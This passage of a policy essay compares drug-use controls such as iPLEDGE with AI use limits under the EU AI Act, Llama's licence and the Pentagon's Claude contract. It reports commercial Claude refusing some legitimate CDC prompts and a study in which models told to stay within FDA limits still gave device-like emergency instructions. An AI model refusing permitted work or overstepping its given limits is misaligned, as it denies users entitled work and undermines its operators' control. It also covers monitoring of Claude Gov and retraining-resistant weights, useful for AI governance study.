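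The free-speech clause of the US Constitution limits this kind of enforcement. A jury convicted Alfred Caronia, a sales representative for the drug Xyrem, of conspiring to introduce a misbranded drug into interstate commerce, on the theory that promoting a drug for a use its label doesn't cover makes it misbranded. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the conviction, with one of three judges dissenting. The court held that the government can't prosecute drug makers and their representatives for speech that promotes the lawful off-label use of an approved drug (Brownlee, Taylor and Gould, *Second Circuit Vacates Misbranding Conviction for Pharmaceutical Representative on First Amendment Grounds*, 2012).

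Doctors may lawfully prescribe off-label, so Caronia was encouraging a legal act, and a government has a harder time justifying a ban on truthful speech about a legal act. Congress and FDA had restricted only the seller, and their decision to leave doctors free to prescribe off-label weakened that restriction.

The ruling didn't legalise off-label marketing. Bexis (2012), a lawyer who blogs about drug litigation, stressed that the case was one man's appeal and that the court had not ordered FDA or the Justice Department to stop anything. Faegre Drinker's *Second Circuit Throws Out Conviction for Off-Label Marketing* (2012) noted that prosecutors could still bring cases that rely partly on off-label promotion. They are still safest targeting false or misleading claims, but proving that a claim is false takes more work than showing that the label doesn't mention it.

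### Isotretinoin: four attempts at control

FDA approved isotretinoin, first sold as Accutane, in 1982 for severe acne that other treatments had not cured. It works very well, but even brief use during pregnancy carries an extremely high risk of severe birth defects, including malformations of the brain, heart and face. The most important restriction therefore bars anyone who is pregnant, or may become pregnant during treatment, from taking it.

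FDA and the manufacturers have tried four increasingly strict ways of enforcing this, which FDA (2023) described in a briefing for its outside advisers. The last column uses different measures, but together they show how often people skipped the required checks.

| From | Method | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Label and letters to doctors | None reported |
| 1988 | Stronger label, education, consent forms and surveys | 36% of women had no pregnancy test before treatment |
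| 2001 | Yellow sticker from the doctor, confirming to the pharmacist that the patient had a negative test | About 9% of women whose prescription had a sticker reported no test |
| 2006 | iPLEDGE, a central database that must authorise each supply | Pharmacies dispensed 0.6 to 2 of every 10,000 prescriptions without authorisation (2017–2021) |

The sticker failed because it relied on the doctor's word and didn't prove that a laboratory had tested the patient. Well over 90% of prescriptions carried one, so pharmacists were following the rule. iPLEDGE replaced the sticker with a number that a pharmacist can obtain only after the doctor and patient have both completed their steps.

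In 2023, a patient who could become pregnant first needed a doctor who had certified in the programme and renewed that certification every year. The doctor enrolled her after a negative pregnancy test and counselled her on the risks. She then had to use two forms of contraception, or abstain from sex, for 30 days before a second test at a certified laboratory. If that was also negative, the doctor entered the result in the database. Patient and doctor each entered her contraception, and the database blocked the prescription if their answers on the main method didn't match. She also had to answer questions to show that she understood the risks.

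A certified pharmacy could only then get an authorisation number and give her the drug. She had seven days from the test to collect it and could receive no more than 30 days' supply, with no refills. She had to repeat the test and the questions every month. Wholesalers agreed to sell only to certified pharmacies, which blocked the simplest way to bypass the database.

### The pregnancies that still occurred

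The programme recorded between 182 and 189 pregnancies in each of the five reporting periods from March 2017 to December 2021, and more than 93% of them involved exposure to the drug. FDA calls this stable, although the last period lasted only nine months. The rate per prescription did stay stable, at roughly one pregnancy for every 10,000 prescriptions. Among patients who could become pregnant, the rate was 0.6 to 0.9 per 1,000.

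Pharmacy checks can't prevent most of these pregnancies. Between 62% and 72% of the pregnant patients conceived while taking the drug, after testing negative. The usual explanations were that they had not used two methods of contraception, that contraception had failed or that they had not remained abstinent. Between one and eight pregnancies in each period involved leftover pills, which patients could take without further authorisation. A few patients were already pregnant when they started, because no test can detect a pregnancy in its first days.

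Testing before the first dose catches some pregnancies in time. The *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) FDA Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2023), from IPMG, the group of companies that sell isotretinoin, reports at least 516 such cases in 16 years. Monthly testing probably also shortens exposure, which lasted a median of 16 or 17 days.

It's less clear that iPLEDGE works better than the sticker did. *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure* (Shin, Cheetham and colleagues) compared the two programmes within one large American health system. Exposed pregnancies fell from 3.11 to 2.67 per 1,000 courses of treatment. The study included only 29 exposed pregnancies, so the difference could easily be chance, and the results are compatible with anything from a 64% fall in risk to a 61% rise. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that a larger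 analysis of adverse-event reports to FDA found that iPLEDGE had not reduced the rate of exposure more than the earlier programme.

The official counts are uncertain as well. ConsultantLive's *Fetal Isotretinoin Exposure Remains Steady, Despite iPLEDGE* gives 4,647 pregnancies reported to the FDA between 2006 and 2017. The programme's own registry had recorded only 2,720 by December 2021. Adverse-event databases can contain duplicates, but the registry depends on patients and doctors to report pregnancies, so it may well miss many.

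Canada shows what might happen with much less control. Its programme calls for written consent, two negative tests and two forms of contraception, but nobody monitors whether patients comply. IPMG cites a study of 59,271 Canadian users between 1996 and 2011 that estimated 16 to 24 pregnancies per 1,000 during treatment, at least 17 times the iPLEDGE registry's rate. The figures from Shin and colleagues make a fairer comparison because they don't depend on the registry, and the Canadian rate is still six to nine times higher than theirs. Differences between the patients could explain part of the gap. But the American health system's rate was already low under the sticker programme, so the central database may have added little to the earlier controls.

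### What the checks cost patients

About half of isotretinoin patients can't become pregnant, but the programme enrols them too. FDA wants them enrolled because enrolment makes doctors assess whether each patient could become pregnant, and because pharmacists can't tell this from a name or appearance. Until recently, doctors had to log on every month to confirm that they had counselled these patients. In the year to February 2023, missing confirmations caused 72% to 78% of the refusals to dispense the drug to this group, and men with acne went without treatment as a result.

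Patients who could become pregnant faced longer delays. If they missed the seven-day window for their first prescription, they had to wait at least 19 days after their last pregnancy test before taking another. From March 2017 this happened 173,311 times, and the repeat tests found 12 pregnancies. The programme therefore delayed treatment about 14,400 times for each exposure it prevented. The severity of the birth defects might justify even that ratio, but the patients who waited got no benefit from the delay.

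A central database can also fail for everyone at once. In December 2021 the manufacturers moved iPLEDGE to a new contractor, and user records didn't transfer properly. Doctors, pharmacists and patients couldn't log in, and the call centre couldn't handle the calls. A month later, FDA was still reporting interrupted treatment. It had proposed two temporary fixes, which the manufacturers said they couldn't introduce quickly.

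Despite these burdens, pharmacies dispensed about 2 million prescriptions for the drug in 2022, up from 1.06 million in 2013. But the total doesn't show how many patients gave up or never asked for it.

FDA has since loosened the rules. Its *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* describes changes it approved in February 2026, which took effect 180 days later. They ended the 19-day wait and the monthly paperwork for patients who can't become pregnant. They also let doctors accept home pregnancy tests during and after treatment, but not before it.

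Home pregnancy tests save patients a trip but are easier to fake. FDA had allowed them during the Covid-19 pandemic, and one institution found that 15.7% of 89 patients had falsified results. Some sent stock photographs from the internet, and others sent the same picture more than once. In 2023, FDA's reviewers advised against keeping home tests, but reported pregnancies had not risen during the pandemic, and the agency kept the tests to make access easier. Doctors now have to set up their own safeguards against faked results.

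### Why FDA ended the clozapine programme

Clozapine is generally considered the most effective drug for schizophrenia, and it can help patients who haven't responded to anything else, according to The Medical Letter (2025). It can also cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of white blood cells that can lead to fatal infections. Under a programme that began in 2015, doctors, pharmacies and patients had to enrol, and doctors had to report blood counts before a pharmacy could supply the drug.

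FDA stopped expecting people to take part in the clozapine programme on 24 February 2025 and formally removed it on 13 June. The risk remains, so FDA (2025) still recommends the same blood tests, and the label still carries FDA's most prominent type of warning. The agency concluded that doctors understood the danger far better than in 1989, when it approved the drug, and that the label was now enough to make them test. Its outside advisers agreed that monitoring should continue but saw no further need to document it in a central system. Patients and carers had told the advisers that the programme sometimes kept people from getting the drug.

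FDA based the decision on a literature review, adverse-event reports and studies with a Boston hospital, the Department of Veterans Affairs and its own safety-monitoring network, which together covered 20 years. The evidence is extensive, but some of it describes doctors who had to report blood counts. FDA therefore had to predict, in part, how many would keep testing once supply no longer depended on it.

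The prediction is more plausible for clozapine than for isotretinoin. A clozapine patient who skips a blood test risks their own life, and the prescribing doctor is also responsible for monitoring side effects. With isotretinoin, the greatest harm falls on a child who has no say in the treatment. Missing a dose of clozapine can also be dangerous because it delays treatment of severe schizophrenia, while a delay in treating acne is merely unpleasant.

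### What a check at each supply adds to a label

A label works by informing people, but people often know a rule without following it. iPLEDGE also required pregnancy tests after treatment, because the drug remains dangerous for a month. In the 2021 reporting period, 83.4% of patients correctly answered a question about these tests, but 80.2% of those who finished treatment didn't complete them. The same patients had taken a test every month during treatment, when their next supply depended on it. After treatment they already had all their pills, so the programme had nothing left to withhold.

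Checking each supply also produces records. The FDA knows how many isotretinoin prescriptions pharmacies fill, how many they fill without authorisation, and roughly how many pregnancies follow. For most other drugs, researchers still disagree about whether off-label use is 21% or 44%.

But closed distribution doesn't enforce the approved use. Before it authorises a prescription, iPLEDGE checks the doctor's certification, the pregnancy test, the contraception and the dates, but not the diagnosis. Doctors prescribe isotretinoin off-label for neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, and for inherited skin disorders, and the programme wouldn't stop them from prescribing it for mild acne. FDA made the limit enforceable by basing it on a laboratory test instead of the purpose of the prescription. A company that hosts an AI model can also check every request, but it has no comparable test for what the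 user intends.

Closed distribution suits a severe harm that a reliable test can predict when the product is supplied, particularly when the person at risk isn't the one deciding whether to use it. Even then, every legitimate user has to go through the checks, and the burden grows with each condition added to catch the last few cases. The 19-day wait prevented about two or three exposures a year before FDA decided that preventing them no longer justified the delay.

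## AI rules based on stated purpose: the EU AI Act and US medical devices

Like drug approval, the European Union's AI Act and American medical device law both start from what the maker says a product is for. This can work for software that does one job, but a general-purpose model can do thousands, and its maker can largely choose the model's legal category through its terms of use and advertising.

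### Intended purpose in the AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" AI systems. Under the Act, a "provider" is the company that puts a system on the market, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses it.

Under the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. Otherwise, it is high-risk only if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The employment entry includes systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, and ranking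 applicants normally involves profiling.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) quote the Act's definition of intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as specified in the instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is a separate category that by definition falls outside the intended purpose. Intended purpose is the second question in the checklist in the AI Act Service Desk's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, after whether the software counts as AI.

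Under the draft guidelines, the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of a general chatbot's intended purpose if the provider presents the chatbot as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the company's examples or marketing promote it. For example, a chatbot would be high-risk if its provider banned recruitment in the terms but advertised how quickly it sorts CVs.

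But under the draft, providers need only describe their limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all their materials. They don't have to make the limits work, so a company whose marketing matches its terms can leave the high-risk category without building a filter or checking any customers. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, with a final version due by the end of the year.

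The Act also has rules that don't depend on purpose. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, explains that the law regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Developers of general-purpose models must document them regardless of how customers use them, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. Neither duty involves testing whether a model ranks job applicants fairly.

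### Deployers, and how a user becomes a provider

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's own duties for a high-risk system. The deployer must use the system according to the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its performance, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, and anyone using an Annex III system to help make decisions about people must tell those people.

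The duty to follow instructions comes close to a legally binding use limit, but it applies only to systems that are already high-risk. A deployer that uses an ordinary system for a purpose on the Annex III list falls under a different rule, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*. Anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider and must meet all the obligations the original maker would have had for a high-risk system.

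The original maker must help a customer who turns its system into a high-risk one. Amendments adopted in July 2026 specify that this help means technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. A maker that has "clearly specified" that its system is not to become high-risk has no such duty. A sentence in the terms ruling out high-risk uses can therefore keep the maker's own product out of the high-risk category and also relieve the maker of helping a customer who ignores the restriction.

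### A chatbot that ranks job applicants

Suppose the high-risk rules already apply, and a manager with 200 applications for one job pastes them into a general chatbot and asks for the ten best, in order. The chatbot's terms exclude recruitment, and its marketing doesn't contradict them.

The chatbot company would probably have no obligations under those rules, because recruitment isn't part of its intended purpose. But the employer might. The law firm DLA Piper (2026), discussing tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, argues that the user determines the specific use and so may take on the provider's obligations when that use is high-risk. On this reading, the employer became the provider of a recruitment system when the manager made the request. It would need a risk management process, technical documentation, evidence of accuracy and an entry in the EU's public database. It would certify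 all this itself, since Annex III currently calls for outside assessors only for biometric systems.

An employer could hardly do any of that for a model it rents by the month. The Act requires the developer to publish a summary of the model's training data, but the employer would need much more than that to document the system or show that it ranks people accurately. The only sensible way to comply would be to stop using the model to rank people, or to buy a product sold for recruitment. Lawmakers may have wanted that result, but it depends on the manager knowing the rule.

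It is also unclear whether typing a prompt changes a system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines by what the provider has written. If it doesn't, the employer has broken its contract with the chatbot company, but neither the employer nor anyone else has high-risk duties. DLA Piper's reading fits Article 25 better, since that article expressly mentions general-purpose systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, notes that the EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on these responsibilities.

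The model maker's duties are also uncertain. A separate paragraph of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company supplying its AI model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, with no exception for suppliers that ruled out the use. An employer might try to rely on that paragraph, but a court seems unlikely to force a chatbot company to sign an agreement supporting a use it had forbidden.

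Applicants should find out, because the employer has to tell them. But an employer that doesn't realise it is using a high-risk system won't send the notice, and rejected applicants rarely learn how the shortlist was made. The chatbot company may be able to see the request, but the high-risk rules don't require it to look for recruitment uses, and a CV pasted by an employer looks much like one pasted by somebody who wants help with their own. The use would most likely be discovered through a colleague's complaint, or through a discrimination claim in which the employer has to explain its decision.

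A complaint might then reach the wrong office. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also built the underlying model, including the big chatbots. National authorities still supervise outside companies that use those systems. A national inspector who suspected that the chatbot company had encouraged the use of its system for recruitment would have to ask the AI Office to investigate, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

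Standard Intelligence's *Deployer handbook* gives the maximum fine for deployers, such as the employer here, as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The same maximum applies to providers. The higher amount applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones, and the July amendments extended the lower maximum to firms slightly above the old size limit. An employer with a turnover of €100 million would therefore face a maximum of €15 million or €3 million, depending on whether it qualified. Either amount is far more than the manager saved by not reading the applications. As with diesel, however, the deterrent depends on the chance of being caught, and an inspector checking how an AI model was used has no marker like the dye in diesel to look for.

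### What applies in December 2026

None of those high-risk duties applies yet, because the July 2026 regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The table is based on the adopted text.

| Rules | Start date | Apply on 5 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned AI practices | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Yes |
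| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale | Yes |
| Ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including recruitment | 2 December 2027 | No |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 | No |

Articles 25 and 26 were due to apply to recruitment from 2 August 2026 but have been postponed. An employer that ranks applicants with a chatbot today therefore isn't breaching the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, though it may be breaking its contract, data protection law or equality law.

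The European Union attributed the delay mainly to missing technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The European bodies writing the standards had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to European Parliament Research, these bodies published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the provider first sold a system of that type and model, so the provider can go on selling identical copies afterwards. An employer that set up its own chatbot-based ranking tool in November 2027 might argue that it had put the system into service in time. That argument would weaken whenever the chatbot company replaced the underlying model, which happens often. Systems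 intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The same regulation uses a different test for sexual images. A provider may not sell a system *intended* to make intimate images of real people without their consent. It also may not sell a system if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent them and corrects misuse once somebody reports it. The European Union suggests safeguards such as cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. European lawmakers evidently didn't trust stated purpose to protect people from this harm, since a maker can't satisfy the rule by writing "no nude images" in its terms.

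### Intended use in American device law

American law also defines a medical device by purpose. A product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, treat or prevent disease. The FDA judges intent objectively, from labels, advertisements, spoken claims, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale.

A disclaimer doesn't always protect the seller. In July 2025, FDA sent a warning letter to Whoop, which makes fitness wristbands, over a feature that estimated blood pressure. Whoop called it a wellness feature, but FDA replied that measuring blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure.

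Since then FDA has moved towards the company's position. In January 2026 it revised its guidance on "general wellness" products, which encourage a healthy lifestyle and make no claims about disease. Under the new version, a wearable that estimates blood pressure without surgery or needles can count as a wellness product if the maker sells it only for wellness and meets certain conditions. Two products can therefore take the same sensor reading, and FDA may regulate only the one sold for medical use as a medical device.

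The second document FDA revised that month covers decision-support software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, removed some of this software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart traces.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
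- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they needn't rely mainly on the software.

FDA previously held that software offering a single recommendation, rather than a list of options, failed the third condition. Under the 2026 guidance, it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The change helps companies that sell AI tools to doctors, since language models usually output a single recommendation when asked for a treatment.

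A general chatbot normally falls outside device regulation because its maker doesn't sell it for diagnosis or treatment. This exemption doesn't normally apply, since it covers only software for professionals and most people who ask chatbots about their health are patients. If a company put the same model in an app advertised as a way to find out whether a mole is cancerous, the app would be a device. FDA could probably stretch the idea of objective intent to cover a general chatbot with well-known medical uses, but it would then have to explain why a search engine or a medical encyclopaedia was different.

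### Health questions to general chatbots

These uses are common. In January 2026, OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness, and that more than 40 million did so every day. OpenAI benefits from reporting large numbers, and "wellness" can include minor questions, such as how to stretch. An independent 2024 survey by KFF, an American health research organisation, found that about one in six US adults used chatbots for health information at least once a month.

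OpenAI published the weekly figure when it launched ChatGPT Health, a separate area of ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records and fitness apps. OpenAI states that the service isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. A company can therefore know that hundreds of millions of people ask its product medical questions, build a feature for them and still disclaim a medical purpose.

Doctors use general models too. *Generative artificial intelligence in primary care* (Blease et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 general practitioners in the UK and found that 20% had used generative AI tools in clinical practice. Of those users, 28% had asked for possible diagnoses. A general chatbot has no approved medical use, so using one this way differs from off-label use of an approved product.

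It's uncertain how much this helps. In a randomised trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), 50 American doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored considerably higher than either group. Newer models are much stronger, but the trial suggests that a good model doesn't automatically improve its user's performance.

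Patients may have more trouble. In a randomised study, Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios to about 1,300 members of the British public and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. When given the full scenario directly, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in about a third of cases, no better than a control group using whatever they normally would. Users left out important details or didn't pick the right answer from what the chatbot told them. The models were from 2024, so the size of the gap is probably out of date.

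In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like decision support*, Weissman and colleagues (2025) gave two models FDA's criteria for decision support that doesn't count as a device and asked them to stay within those limits. In simulated emergencies, the models still often gave specific, urgent instructions of the kind that FDA would regulate in a medical product.

### Are the duties on the right people?

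The best argument for purpose-based rules is that they put duties on whoever chooses the use. An employer that uses a chatbot to rank job applicants knows what the job requires and who applied, and it decides whether a person checks the ranking. The chatbot company can't test its model for fairness in every occupation in every country. Making it try would be expensive and might lead it to block harmless requests, such as requests for help with a covering letter.

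Recruitment supports this argument in principle, because an employer is an identifiable organisation with money and records, and it gains from the use it has chosen. But Article 25 gives the employer the full duties of a provider, with no right to the maker's help if the terms excluded recruitment, and the employer may not know that this has happened. Requiring chatbot companies to warn business customers when a request looks like an Annex III use would address the last problem cheaply, even if the warning missed many cases.

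Purpose-based rules are much harder to apply to health, because the person choosing the use is usually a patient, and nobody proposes that patients carry out conformity assessments. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU sensibly exempts individuals from deployer duties when they use AI for purely personal purposes. When doctors use a chatbot, they still have professional duties and can be sued for malpractice. When patients use one alone, the maker has disclaimed the purpose and the user has no duties, so purpose-based rules make nobody responsible for the risk.

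Treating every foreseeable use as intended would make the rules too broad. A general chatbot would become a medical device, a recruitment system and a credit-scoring tool on release, and people with no doctor to ask would lose something many find useful. A narrower approach would follow the European rule on intimate images, which requires reasonable safeguards against a specified harm rather than approval for each foreseeable use. For health, a regulator could require makers to test how ordinary people fare when they use the chatbot in emergencies, and to fix any problems, without requiring proof that it can diagnose disease.

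## Use limits by licence and contract: open-weight models and the Pentagon's Claude

Where the law places few duties on the use of a general-purpose model, the maker's own terms may be the only limit on what customers do with it. Such terms work only if the maker can detect breaches and respond to them. Meta put use limits in the licence for its downloadable Llama models, and Anthropic put them in the terms for the version of Claude it supplied to the US military, but neither company could see what users did with its model.

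### What Llama's licence forbids

Llama users agree to Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which prohibits using the model for military purposes, warfare, espionage, nuclear industry applications, weapons development or the operation of critical infrastructure. Most of these bans restrict the purpose of use rather than the kind of output. For example, a newspaper may use Llama to summarise reports of troop movements, but an army's intelligence staff may not, even if the summaries are identical.

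Meta reads some of these limits strictly. Its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electric company that wants help managing Burlington's grid. The company may not use Llama for this, even with an official certificate as an infrastructure operator. The Llama 4 policy also limits who may use the models. People and companies based in the European Union have no right to use the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, but they may use finished products that contain them.

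Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* already had the military ban. The Llama 4 version added references to US laws on biological and chemical weapons, and a ban on intentionally removing usage restrictions or other safety measures. Someone who strips out Llama 4's safeguards therefore breaks the terms even before using the altered model.

Meta is unlikely to notice if someone breaks its use policy. Its FAQ states that once someone has downloaded a model, the company can't see the model's inputs or outputs unless the user sends or publishes them. Meta therefore depends on other people to report violations, and the policy gives an email address for doing so. If Meta learns of a breach, it can end the licence agreement, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. An established company would probably comply to avoid a lawsuit, but someone who broke the terms deliberately could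 keep running the model.

Developers have also disclosed little about how they enforce such terms. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes a 2023 review of ten leading developers. All ten published their permitted and prohibited uses, but only three explained how they enforced these limits.

### Llama in Chinese military research

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report from November 2024, described a June 2024 paper by six researchers at three institutions, two of which were under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy. The researchers had taken an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters and trained it further on military dialogues to make ChatBIT, which they intended to gather intelligence and inform operational decisions. In another paper, two researchers at a Chinese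 state aviation company described using Llama 2 to train jamming strategies for electronic warfare.

Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its policy, and that it took measures to prevent misuse. But it had released the model publicly, so it had few ways to enforce the ban against researchers in Beijing.

ChatBIT may not have been much use to the Chinese military. The researchers trained it on only 100,000 dialogue records, and Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, questioned what they could have achieved with so few. Reuters couldn't confirm what the tool could do, and the paper didn't say whether anyone had put it into service. The case is stronger evidence about how breaches are detected. Outsiders learned of this one because the researchers published their work, which an army keeping its work secret would not have done. We can't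 tell from this case how often people break Llama's military ban.

Meta made its own exception the same month. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) announced that Llama was available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. One contractor, Scale AI, was adapting the model for tasks such as planning operations and finding adversaries' weaknesses. The Llama 4 policy still banned military use the following year, but Meta considers requests for prohibited uses case by case.

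In effect, Meta replaced a ban on a particular use with an approval for listed users, but anyone not on the list can still download the weights. The following July, RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, still described enforcing the ban as a challenge.

### How licence terms get lost

Developers often build new models and applications on old ones, and each developer has to pass on the original limits. Llama's licence, for example, requires anyone who distributes a product built on Llama to include a copy of the licence. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often developers pass licence terms on.

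The researchers collected licence information for 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. They then searched GitHub, a website for sharing software, for code that named any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes". To exclude projects that only mentioned a model, they checked that the code ran it. This left 6,999 models in 136,375 projects. They compared each model's licence with the licences in the projects that used it.

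Of 362,424 links between a model and an application, 128,568 (35.5%) broke the model's licence by the researchers' rules. In 85% of those cases, the model had a licence written specifically for AI, which often restricts uses, and the application had a permissive licence, which allows almost anything. Only 0.4% of links from models with AI licences led to an application with the same type of licence. The share was 6.7% for non-commercial licences and 25.3% for copyleft licences, which require anyone who adapts the software to share the result on the same terms. Programmers may keep copyleft licences more often because they have had decades to get used to them.

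The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how the researchers read the licences. When they used a compatibility chart from the European Union's licensing tool, they flagged only 3.2% of the same links, because that chart was designed for ordinary software and doesn't cover use limits. The researchers' own chart does cover them, so it suits the question better, but it may overcount because they searched for code that calls a model by name, which a project can do without containing the weights. Whoever runs the code may still download the model from Hugging Face and see the original licence there.

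Most programmers who drop Llama's licence terms are probably not using the model for something the terms forbid, such as building weapons. But the next user may break a term without knowing it exists, as with the StarLink seed tag that didn't mention human food. Jewitt and colleagues found that choosing a compatible licence would fix 86.4% of the licence conflicts between models and applications. Software could suggest one automatically, which would help developers who are careless about licences, though it wouldn't stop anyone who breaks the terms dishonestly.

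Licences also tend to loosen when developers turn one model into another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about 2 million models on Hugging Face, found that licences tend to change from restrictive ones, such as those for Llama and Google's Gemma, to permissive ones. Many models have no use limits in the first place, so a developer who dislikes Llama's terms can often pick another model. According to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025), 12.1% of models on Hugging Face had Responsible AI Licenses, which restrict uses, while 61.5% had standard open-source licences, which do not.

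Websites that host models can enforce some licence terms. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed models related to the Chinese president Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023, including one called "XiJinPing Singing". Its staff publicly cited a section of the underlying project's licence. A website can act much faster than a court, and removing a model makes it harder for casual users to find. But the website can't delete copies that people have already downloaded. Its staff also usually see only the model and its description, not what users do with it.

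### Building the limit into the weights

A licence can't stop people from misusing a model they have downloaded, so some researchers have tried to build the limit into the model. One method is to leave a dangerous subject out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Another is to train the model so that retraining it later on a restricted task is slow, expensive or damaging to its other abilities. Either method could help restrict narrow knowledge that few legitimate users need, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

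Neither method suits a limit based on purpose. ChatBIT's makers wanted a model that could answer questions, digest reports and hold a conversation. Businesses want the same abilities from an office assistant, so a developer can't remove them for soldiers without also removing them for businesses. Binding a model to one task is more realistic when the task is narrow, such as reading one kind of scan, but the developer then gives up most of what makes a general-purpose model valuable.

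Resistance to retraining is also hard to prove. A test can show only that a model withstood the methods the testers tried, with the time and computing power they had. People who download the weights can keep trying for years, using methods nobody had thought of at release, and the developer can't recall the model if one of them works. Developers should therefore expect such resistance to make misuse harder, but decide whether to publish the weights on the assumption that someone will eventually overcome it.

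### Claude's two forbidden uses

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon should have been easier to enforce than Llama's licence because it applied to one known customer and, by 2026, prohibited very few uses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the agreement worked and how it broke down.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon obtained it through other companies' platforms, and those companies accepted a looser usage policy than the public one. By January 2026 the policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

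Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A better model could overcome the reliability objection, much as a new trial can add a use to a drug's label. The concern about surveillance law would probably remain, or even grow, as models improved.

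### What Anthropic could see

Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had weaker monitoring than commercial Claude. A monitor scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything.

Anthropic also couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts, alter a model after delivery or shut it down. To change anything, it had to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers would test before approving. The court called the use policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had never published Claude's weights, but once it delivered the model to the military, it had little more technical control than Meta has over a downloaded copy of Llama.

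Technical limits can also block legitimate work by mistake. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A contractual limit would have avoided these refusals, but it wouldn't have stopped anyone from using the model for something forbidden.

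Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so it had to rely on what others told it, and even asking questions caused friction. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, an Anthropic executive talking to a software supplier questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. It isn't clear whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or objected to the job itself. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Michael wrote that the contract clearly permitted the use, but he still listed the incident among the reasons for considering the company a risk.

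### From contract dispute to blacklist

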